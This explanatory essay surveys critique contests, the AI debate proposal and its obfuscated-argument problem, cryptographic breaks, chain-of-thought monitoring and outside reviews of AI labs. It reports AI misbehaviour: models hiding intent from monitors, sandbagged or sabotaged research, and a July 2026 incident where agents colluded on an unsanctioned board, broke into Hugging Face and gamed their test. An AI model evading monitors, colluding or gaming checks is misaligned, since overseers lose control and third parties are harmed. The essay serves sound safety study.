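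Lorenzo Venieri won first prize, with a mean score of 7.5 out of 10, for a critique of a DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a separate model that predicts which answers people will like. DeepMind's method trains the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Venieri argued that this avoids some errors introduced by the separate model, but makes it harder to inspect what the system has learned about people's preferences. Researchers can test a small model that does one job more easily than a large general-purpose one. He added that the method does not solve older problems, such as whose preferences to collect in a diverse society.

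This summary is clear and useful, but it may not be entirely accurate. Ramana Kumar gave it 9 for accuracy. The anonymous judge gave it 5 and thought it contained several false or ungrounded claims, but didn't list them. A half-hour call between the two judges might have settled which claims, if any, were wrong.

Second prize went to NicholasKees and Janus for a critique of Cyborgism, their own plan to speed up alignment research by having people work very closely with language models. Third prize went to Momom2 and AIPanic for a critique of OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. The judges disagreed even more about this critique. Ramana Kumar gave it 9 for accuracy and 9 for communication, while Soares gave it 2.

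Soares thought the critics were wrong about one of the paper's tests, but his main objection was that the critique was superficial. He wanted the critics to ask whether the method would help with AI systems dangerous enough to kill everyone. A critique can be accurate about a paper's details and still leave out the question one judge cares about most, so organisers should ask for separate marks on whether a flaw is real and how much it matters.

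Three judges gave this critique two marks each, for accuracy and communication, while Soares gave it one overall mark. AI-Plans averaged all seven marks to get 6.3, so Soares had half as much influence as each of the others. Weighting each judge equally would have given a mean of 5.75. Soares, the harshest judge, also didn't mark another of Venieri's critiques, which averaged 6.1. A 2 from him would have lowered that average to 5.3.

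AI-Plans published the individual marks, so anyone can spot these problems. That is much better than announcing only the winners. But the judges weren't asked whether each flaw was new. Venieri, for example, mostly took a published list of problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback and worked out which ones applied to the new method. That is worth doing, but it would earn only part of the credit for level 3.

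### Did any authors answer?

AI-Plans reported that researchers at DeepMind, xAI and several universities had expressed interest, and that people had used the site to find papers, submit plans for feedback or suggest improvements. There doesn't seem to be a public example of a company or an academic author answering one of its critiques or changing a plan because of one, though some may have read the critiques without responding. NicholasKees and Janus did engage with a critique of their plan, but it was one they had written themselves.

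AI-Plans gradually moved from critique towards research. It held a hackathon on testing AI models, and a participant quoted in *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* says their team's project became a paper at a workshop of ICML, the machine-learning conference. Its *Alignathon*, an online event that asked people to submit plans through the AI-Plans site, had seven people signed up in July 2025.

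In an undated note in *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, online by September 2026, Kumar was looking for a co-founder. He described AI-Plans as making courses to help companies' lawyers sue AI developers and get better contracts from them, with occasional alignment research as a much lower priority. He hoped that legal pressure would make it harder for those developers to raise money. The list of plans and flaws is no longer the organisation's main work.

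### Other contests

Before ELK, Christiano had helped to run a smaller contest, the AI Alignment Prize, with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. Its first round, at the end of 2017, received more than 40 entries. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* reports that the organisers were pleased enough to raise the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, which they divided among six winners.

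In 2022 a contest for criticism of effective altruism received 341 submissions, and its organisers awarded $120,000 to the top 31. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it funds a lot of AI safety research. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of Ajeya Cotra's report, which Kokotajlo's post had also discussed. The contest produced serious criticism of a forecast that many people in AI safety were using, but it's hard to find a decision that changed as a result.

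The AI Alignment Awards, which announced winners in 2023, offered prizes for work on how to build an AI system that lets people shut it down and on how to stop a system from learning the wrong goal in training. There were about 120 entries and seven main prizes of $5,000 or more. One winner, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, later published a paper on the shutdown problem in a philosophy journal and worked with colleagues on training simple agents that don't resist shutdown. He might have done this without the prize, but most contests have no example this clear of a winner continuing the work.

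In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe would be. It received 135 essays and awarded a total of $225,000 to six of them. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs, though they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays.

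That criterion is unusually close to level 5, because the same organisation was deciding which AI projects to fund. But it also measures persuasiveness, so an essay could score well despite being wrong, and an excellent argument for something a judge already believes would score badly. The funder could have reduced both problems by asking judges to write down their probabilities before reading and again a year later, along with any grants they would have made differently.

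| Contest | What it paid for | Entries | Prize money | Per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Alignment research | More than 40 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| ELK | Proposals | 197 | $274,000 | $1,390 |
| Effective altruism criticism contest | Critiques | 341 | $120,000 | $350 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Arguments that changed a judge's mind | 135 | $225,000 | $1,670 |
| First critique-a-thon | Critiques | More than 40 | $500 | Under $12.50 |

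These contests asked for very different amounts of work, so more prize money per entry doesn't necessarily mean better entries. An ELK entrant had to understand a long technical report, while a critique-a-thon submission could be a paragraph.

### Paying for proposals or for critiques

In a contest for proposals, the organisers have to find the flaws. ARC could do this because it had thought about one problem for a long time and had counterexamples ready. An organiser without that preparation would be picking winners by how good the plans look.

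A contest for critiques needs fewer hours per entry, but the judges have to know the plans being critiqued. The December critique-a-thon covered at least eight papers and posts, on subjects from game theory to formal proofs, and few people can judge critiques of all of them well. Judging is much easier when a contest covers a single plan, because the judges study it once, notice duplicates immediately, and can invite its author to respond to the best few critiques.

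A contest can also pay for both proposals and counterexamples. Suppose a proposal survives all the known counterexamples and earns $5,000. The organisers could pay $3,000 straight away and hold back $2,000 for a month. If somebody breaks the proposal in that time, they get the $2,000. Otherwise the author does. The organisers would still have to decide whether a counterexample works, but other people would do much of the searching. Entrants might not like having part of their prize at risk, so the organisers should announce the holdback at the start.

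Credit is harder to divide when people build on each other's ideas. Before the contest opened, ARC gave four prizes for proposals people had already made. One recipient thought he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. The calculation uses the Shapley value, which divides a reward by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and ½ if he comes second, because he then raises the chance of the idea from ½ to 1, so his average is ¼. Few winners will be this scrupulous, but organisers could at least ask on the entry form whose comments had helped.

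### When to publish the counterexamples

ARC published its known counterexamples in advance and said it might add more in the comments during the contest, which new entries would also have to handle. This saves people from spending a week on an idea that a known counterexample already rules out. It also makes the contest harder for late entrants and encourages everyone to think about the problem in the organisers' terms.

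By 14 January ARC had received 30 proposals, and it awarded $70,000 for them. It planned to release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples after the 15 February deadline. About 167 more proposals arrived in the meantime. If ARC had published the first winning ideas and their counterexamples in mid-January, most entrants could have seen them before submitting. Fewer people would have won prizes for the same idea, and some might have found the next idea.

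Publishing early therefore seems better for a contest meant mainly to find new ideas. Waiting makes more sense if the aim is to recruit or teach people, because an organiser learns more about somebody who rediscovers a good idea alone than about somebody who read it in the comments. Organisers can also collect independent attempts for two weeks, publish the counterexamples, and open a second round.

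### Finding judges

Expert time may cost more than the prize money that contest organisers tend to advertise. The December critique-a-thon had at least 15 critiques and five judges. If every judge had spent 20 minutes on every critique, judging would have taken 25 hours in total, worth $2,500 at $100 an hour, while the prizes came to $1,000. Spending even one hour on each ELK proposal would have taken one person five weeks, a lot for an organisation with two researchers.

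The number of entries is also hard to predict, so organisers can promise more than they can deliver. ARC warned entrants that it might not have time to answer them all. A quick first screen helps, though any triage risks wrongly rejecting unusual work. Organisers can also recruit judges before announcing the contest, ask each for a fixed number of hours, and stop accepting entries when those hours are used up.

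Judges should know the plan well and have no reason to protect it. The author knows it best, but may be reluctant to award $400 for showing that it doesn't work. Two outside specialists could decide whether each flaw is real and new, with the author available to answer factual questions. If each specialist had spent an hour on each of the 11 critiques at the first critique-a-thon, judging would have taken 22 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have cost $2,200, more than four times the event's prize fund.

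## Organised attempts to break a proposal

Contest judges need many hours because they have to decide whether each critic's argument is right. A critic who breaks a proposal provides a failure that other people can check. A specialist might need an hour to decide whether to believe a critic's claim that a proposal's three monitors will probably miss the same harmful actions. But if the critic submits an action that gets past all three, anyone with copies of the monitors can confirm it in a minute.

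Making a proposal fail is usually much harder than writing a critique of it, and people may know about a flaw for years before anyone can demonstrate it. In AI safety, the best-documented attempts to break a proposal concern debate, a method that researchers have been breaking and repairing since 2018.

### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know much more than they do. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which one said the most true and useful things. In one example, one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought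 of passports, because each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other left out.

The proposal's central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training systems to win debates should make them honest.

A theorem about ideal debaters supports the claim. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can check. In general, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however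 long it takes.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program had to commit to one false answer at the start. Without that rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

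They listed ten reasons to worry, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear. They also wrote that only experiments could show whether lying was harder in a given setting, which gave critics a definite claim to attack.

### What human debaters found

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates in which people took all the roles. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other a wrong one. The first judges, hired online, often paid little attention. The team then accepted only judges who passed a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

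Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to cheat, and the team kept changing the rules. When these debaters dodged questions, the team made both sides set out explicit claims and argue about one at a time. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. Human debaters can't be copied, so one version of the human experiments used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

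No rule stopped what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these steps is wrong, but neither debater knows which. If *A* is true, the second step is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If *A* is false, only the first step is wrong, because in logic an implication from a false statement counts as true.

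The debater can then defend each step in the same way, which gives four steps with one mistake among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has about a 2% chance of finding the mistake. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as in an honest argument of the same length.

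This problem does not arise in the theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-number example, Bob therefore always knows which half Alice has miscounted.

Other researchers had raised the general problem years before. The experiments added evidence that people could often construct such arguments, apparently for every physics question the team had studied, and that judges had no obvious way to recognise them. This made the objection much stronger than it had been as a theoretical possibility. However, when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, they were told that nobody had tested this systematically.

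Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and concluded that debate was reliable only when an argument was small enough for the debaters to find its flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debate rules under which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which removes much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

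*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Bob's job easier. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one and only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

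Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice scores only by pointing out errors in his probabilities, and she knows no more than he does, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

According to the theorem, Bob can always find suitable estimates without much more computing effort than Alice uses, but how much more depends heavily on the number of subclaims per step. With *q* subclaims, the bound on his effort includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten.

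Bob's new freedom also creates a problem for an honest Alice. If she has a correct proof in which every step matters, he can express a little doubt about each step, and the doubts may add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The theorem's guarantee that she can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of changing between true and false, the answer to the main question changes with probability at most *ρε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*.

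Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If her claim instead depends on *q* steps all being right, one error would overturn it, so *ρ* is *q*. When Alice can't find a stable argument, the rules require rejecting her claim even if it is true. This makes debate less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

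Brown-Cohen and Irving presented *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on the Alignment Forum and left open how often stable arguments exist. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think people should become much less worried about obfuscated arguments. She doubted that the new rules solved her original examples, and her reason seems right. She had asked for a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and these rules reject both. She also thought the paper's title slightly misleading and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

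Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the method assumes they have the same knowledge and abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model, and admitted that the paper hadn't said so plainly. If that assumption is false, a stronger Alice could win with a false argument, so a company using debate would need to know about the assumption.

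### Repairs and new problems in 2026

The 2025 theorem contained a mistake. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others, where it needed the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors. Commenters on the Alignment Forum had discussed what the theorem meant, but none had noticed that its proof was wrong. Rohin Shah had made much the same complaint about forum reviews.

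In October the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a further repair, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this version, Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's argument depends too much on small errors. Otherwise he chooses a subclaim at random, in a way that gives him at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false one if her claim is false. Over *d* levels of argument, his chance of catching her is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

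Suppose there are three levels, each with 99 subclaims, and *ρ* is 4. Each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 191 debates have at least a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. But if all 99 subclaims have to be true, *ρ* is 99, and debate saves nothing over checking them all.

Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box, assuming nothing about how people reach their verdicts. This is probably their most useful result for anyone hoping to fix long, fragile arguments, because it rules out a class of fixes.

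A stable argument often needs independent pieces of evidence, and a judge may not be able to tell whether they are independent, a problem the three-monitor plan shares. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to define this problem precisely. Its author, who doesn't work on debate, says that no specialist has checked the post.

A good strategy also helps only if training finds it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate reading-comprehension questions. Training led either to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to uninformative play. They argue that lack of scale doesn't fully explain the failure, but their models had only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger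 model's verdicts rather than to win the game, which departs from the theory. The result is a good reason not to assume that training will produce honest debaters, though it doesn't contradict the theorem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related argument that research on supervising stronger systems should centre on learning.

Results with human judges have been better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made people's judgements more accurate in five experiments with 507 participants. Weaker AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate. This affects the cost of using debate,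 because Irving and colleagues had expected AI models to judge most debates in place of people.

None of this shows that judges can withstand obfuscated arguments. Irving said in the 2025 discussion that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a test of whether debate very reliably gives the right answer, which is a much higher standard than beating a baseline.

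*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater who makes only accurate statements can still choose which ones the judge hears. Even if the verdict is correct, that choice can influence how the judge interprets the evidence and decides later questions.

### A safety case with debate inside it

In 2025 researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute used debate as the main part of a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims:

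- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

Guan and Hou's experiment raises doubts about the first claim, and obfuscated arguments could undermine the second. The fourth claim is included because debate may not catch everything. One version of the 2025 theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions if its conditions hold closely enough, which is more than 95% when *ε* is 1%. An agent that answers 2,000 questions could then be wrong about almost 100, possibly the most important ones. The October 2026 rules help because their guarantee applies to each question separately, though only if the question has a stable argument.

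Irving also warned that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which makes them biased judges of safety research, the kind of work the sketch covers. If a judge wants to believe that a new safeguard works, a dishonest agent can easily mislead them by saying that it does.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers have tended to write alignment safety cases to justify a system after building it, while safety engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life. This objection seems to apply less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch starts with how to train the agent and continues through its use. But nobody has built the agent, so critics can attack the four claims but not the whole case.

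### Codes, a proof and nine defences

Cryptographers have much more practice at attacking whole designs. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST asked for encryption and digital signature methods that would resist quantum computers. It received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. Each came with a specification, working code and a stated level of security, and anybody could try to break it. NIST cut the list to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four methods to standardise and kept four more for further study.

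Some submissions were broken within weeks, but others lasted for years before anyone broke them. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST kept SIKE and three other methods for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a 1997 theorem from an area of pure mathematics that few cryptographers knew. Microsoft paid them a $50,000 prize it had offered for breaking a small version, and the designers of SIKE told people not to use it.

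Mathematicians organised themselves much faster in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a proof of about 100 pages that P is not NP. The claim is roughly that a computer can't quickly solve some problems whose answers it can quickly check. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan hosted the discussion on Lipton's blog, while volunteers collected the objections on a wiki belonging to Polymath, a project for doing mathematics in public. Within about a week, specialists broadly agreed that the proof had serious gaps.

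One of the critics' methods could be useful in debate. They noticed that Deolalikar's strategy seemed to apply equally well to a kind of puzzle that computers can solve quickly. An argument that proves an easy problem to be hard must contain an error, even if nobody has found it yet. Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic Deolalikar had used, then identified specific flaws. Deolalikar said he would repair the proof, but no accepted version has appeared.

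In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences against small changes to an image that fool a classifier. The ICLR conference had just accepted all nine. Six failed completely and one partly, so only two claims survived. No published reply seems to have restored a broken claim. Researchers who proposed later defences tried harder to attack their own work, but in 2020 Carlini and three colleagues broke 13 defences that had been tested this way. Schneier gave amateur cipher designers the same lesson, that failing to break your own cipher is little evidence that it is secure.

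### What safety proposals can borrow

In these cases, outsiders knew exactly what the proposal claimed and had what they needed to attack it. Breaking it brought them money or professional credit. They also had enough time, though the amount needed varied enormously.

| Proposal | What failed | Time from publication or submission |
|---|---|---|
| Deolalikar's proof | Central argument | About a week |
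| Nine classifier defences | Six completely, one partly | About three months |
| Prover-estimator debate | Definition in the main theorem | At most 13 months |
| The original debate proposal | Honest debater can't locate the flaw | About two and a half years |
| Rainbow | Secret key recovered | Just over four years |
| SIKE | Secret key recovered | Nearly five years |

Safety proposals for future systems can meet the first condition only in part. Anyone could attack debate's theorems without an AI system, and people could play the debaters to test claims about human judges. Researchers can test training on today's models, but if it fails, a defender can reply that larger models would do better. Nobody can yet test the claim that a system far more capable than its judges will stay honest.

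Cryptographers also have to plan for attackers who don't exist, since nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break today's codes. But they have a precise mathematical description of what such a machine could do, so they can test a design against it on paper. Nobody has a comparable description of what a superhuman debater could persuade a person to believe. A debate method that survives every human attacker might therefore fail against the system it is meant to control.

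Access is easy to provide for a theorem but much harder for a company's monitors or models. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a design except the secret key, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883. A monitoring plan should meet a similar standard, because the AI system may well have read it. The company might reasonably refuse to publish its monitors, since criminals could practise on them, but it could give copies to selected outsiders and publish how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded.

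Rewards are easier to arrange. The attack on SIKE and the 2018 re-evaluation of classifier defences both won best-paper awards at leading conferences. ARC's ELK contest offered money for new counterexamples. The three researchers who corrected the debate theorem became co-authors. Offering co-authorship takes nothing away from the original authors and gives critics a reason to help with the repair.

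Time is probably the hardest condition for a company to meet. It can't wait five years to see whether someone breaks the safeguards on a model it will replace in a few months. But it could publish a method well before any model depends on it, and reuse the method once it has survived some attacks. NIST kept candidates based on different kinds of mathematics, so it still had other methods when SIKE failed. Similarly, a company that relied on debate would need a second safeguard that still works when the human judge is wrong.

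## Reviews between AI companies and by outside bodies

A company that won't publish its monitors could still show them to somebody who understands them. But many of the people best qualified to find the flaws work for competitors, from whom the company most wants to keep its trade secrets. Outside assessors, which are bodies independent of the developer that examine its models, reports or safety arguments, are less of a commercial threat. However, there are few of them, and the developer usually decides what they see. AI companies have tried both kinds of reviewer, starting with arrangements that revealed very little.

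### A joint statement on readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations published a joint paper on keeping this text useful for safety, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They explained that an automatic monitor can check the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

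This works partly because the design of current models forces them to write down intermediate results and read them back when they carry out a long series of steps that depend on each other, much as people multiply large numbers on paper. A model planning complicated sabotage would therefore probably have to write down some of the plan, though it could still leave out the incriminating part. It might not need to write anything down for a simple misdeed.

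Developers could easily lose this advantage by accident. If a company trains a model to avoid any reasoning that its monitor flags, the model may learn to behave, or it may learn to misbehave without writing about it, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. New designs that reason in internal numbers might produce no readable reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to develop measures of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany new models), and consider them in decisions about training and release. For example, if a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

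The first request has had the clearest response. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score the reasoning for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). OpenAI published its own set of 13 evaluations that December. Some outside assessors can now also read models' raw reasoning, which they could not do with most commercial products. But it's hard to find a public case of a developer going back to an earlier version, or giving up a new design, to keep the reasoning readable.

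The wording of the requests may be part of the reason. A developer asked only to "consider" a score can look at it, ignore it and still claim to have complied. The paper also represents its authors' views, not necessarily those of their employers. A promise to publish the score of every new model and explain any large drop would have been much easier to check, though fewer people might have signed it.

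### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in parallel that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models for sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse, and for the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Some of the safeguards outside the models were off, so the tests showed more about the models than about the products people use.

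None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 did best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to go along with misuse. In the other half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

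Competitors are useful testers of each other's models because they have the expertise and no reason to be lenient. But a developer has often used its in-house tests to improve its own models, so a competitor's models can look worse on those tests. Independent tests would be fairer for ranking the two companies, though they matter less if the aim is only to find flaws.

The exercise also covered much less than a review of a safety proposal would, because each company tested only finished models. If OpenAI had guarded an agent with three monitors built from the same model, Anthropic would not have learned this from the tests.

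The results also went out of date quickly. By the time they were published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination. The two companies don't seem to have published a second round. Commercial rivalry probably made cooperation harder. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing the company of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products.

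Competition law could become a problem if developers cooperate more closely. Publishing tests of a competitor's public model is much like publishing a product review. But if two companies agreed to hold back their next models until both had fixed a flaw, a regulator might treat that as an agreement to restrict supply, which US law can forbid even when the motive is good. Companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A similar statement about AI safety findings would help, since lawyers tend to advise against anything whose legality is unclear.

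Companies can avoid much of the difficulty by sharing confidential information with an outside body instead of with each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. METR intends to repeat this periodically, whether or not any company is releasing a model.

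This gives METR a view across the industry that no company has. It also lets the companies decide what the public learns. An assessor could publish how many details each company refused to release, without revealing what they were.

### Reviewing a company's own argument

Testing a model can show that it misbehaves, but to judge whether the developer has good reasons for calling it safe, somebody has to read the developer's argument and the evidence behind it.

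In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. METR's reviewers received both the full and the redacted drafts, along with other material, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

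Showing METR both the full and redacted reports is a good way to handle trade secrets. Someone who reads only the redacted report can't tell whether a missing paragraph contains a harmless commercial detail or the weakest step in the argument. METR could compare the two versions and say whether the missing parts mattered. The public still has to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting the company about what it has hidden.

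Independent review is harder to arrange in such a small field. One of the report's four main authors, Holden Karnofsky, had earlier sat on the board of ARC, where METR began as a team. A financial auditor would have to disclose a similar connection, and reviewers of safety arguments should too, although this connection is no evidence that METR reviewed the report leniently.

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows more of the exchange between Anthropic and METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version of 11 February. METR thought the evidence was generally clear but wanted further analysis in some places. It also reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. On 12 March METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on how the second differed from the first.

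Publishing both the first and final reviews is much better than publishing only the final one, which would make a company that had fixed six problems look the same as one that had none to fix. If an objection appears only in the first review, readers can check whether Anthropic answered it. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the dangers of automating research and development.

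In both cases METR described changes that the public couldn't yet read. It expected Anthropic's public version to match the changes in substance, and promised another review if that version differed in ways that mattered. This is a sensible safeguard, and it lets Anthropic finish the wording without sending METR every draft.

These reviews reached level 4 on the report's scale of success because the author revised the document. It is harder to establish whether they reached level 5. Customers were already using Opus 4.6 when the reviews came out, so the reviews can't have affected its release, though they could affect how Anthropic argues for the next model. To influence a release, a review has to start while the developer is still training the model.

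### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

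In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days working together to get their cheating accepted. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored, which gives OpenAI something specific to look for in its training.

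OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had divided the items among themselves and read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

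They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later complained that these agents often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. Investigators can estimate how common such errors are by rereading the originals behind a random sample of the AI summaries. If they checked 59 summaries and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the summaries had one.

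The report handles redaction well. It begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. A company with reasonable redactions loses nothing from such a statement, and every outside review could include one.

One reader still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and has legal powers to obtain evidence, so an airline can't limit its access to two days. The Decoder reports that METR has called for something in between. Companies would log incidents of this kind and submit the worst to a deeper investigation of what drove the behaviour and how training had produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigation.

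The investigators' report is hard to credit with OpenAI's stricter safeguards, since the attack itself would have forced the company to act. A clearer effect came in November, when OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors might have missed.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with external auditors or evaluators.

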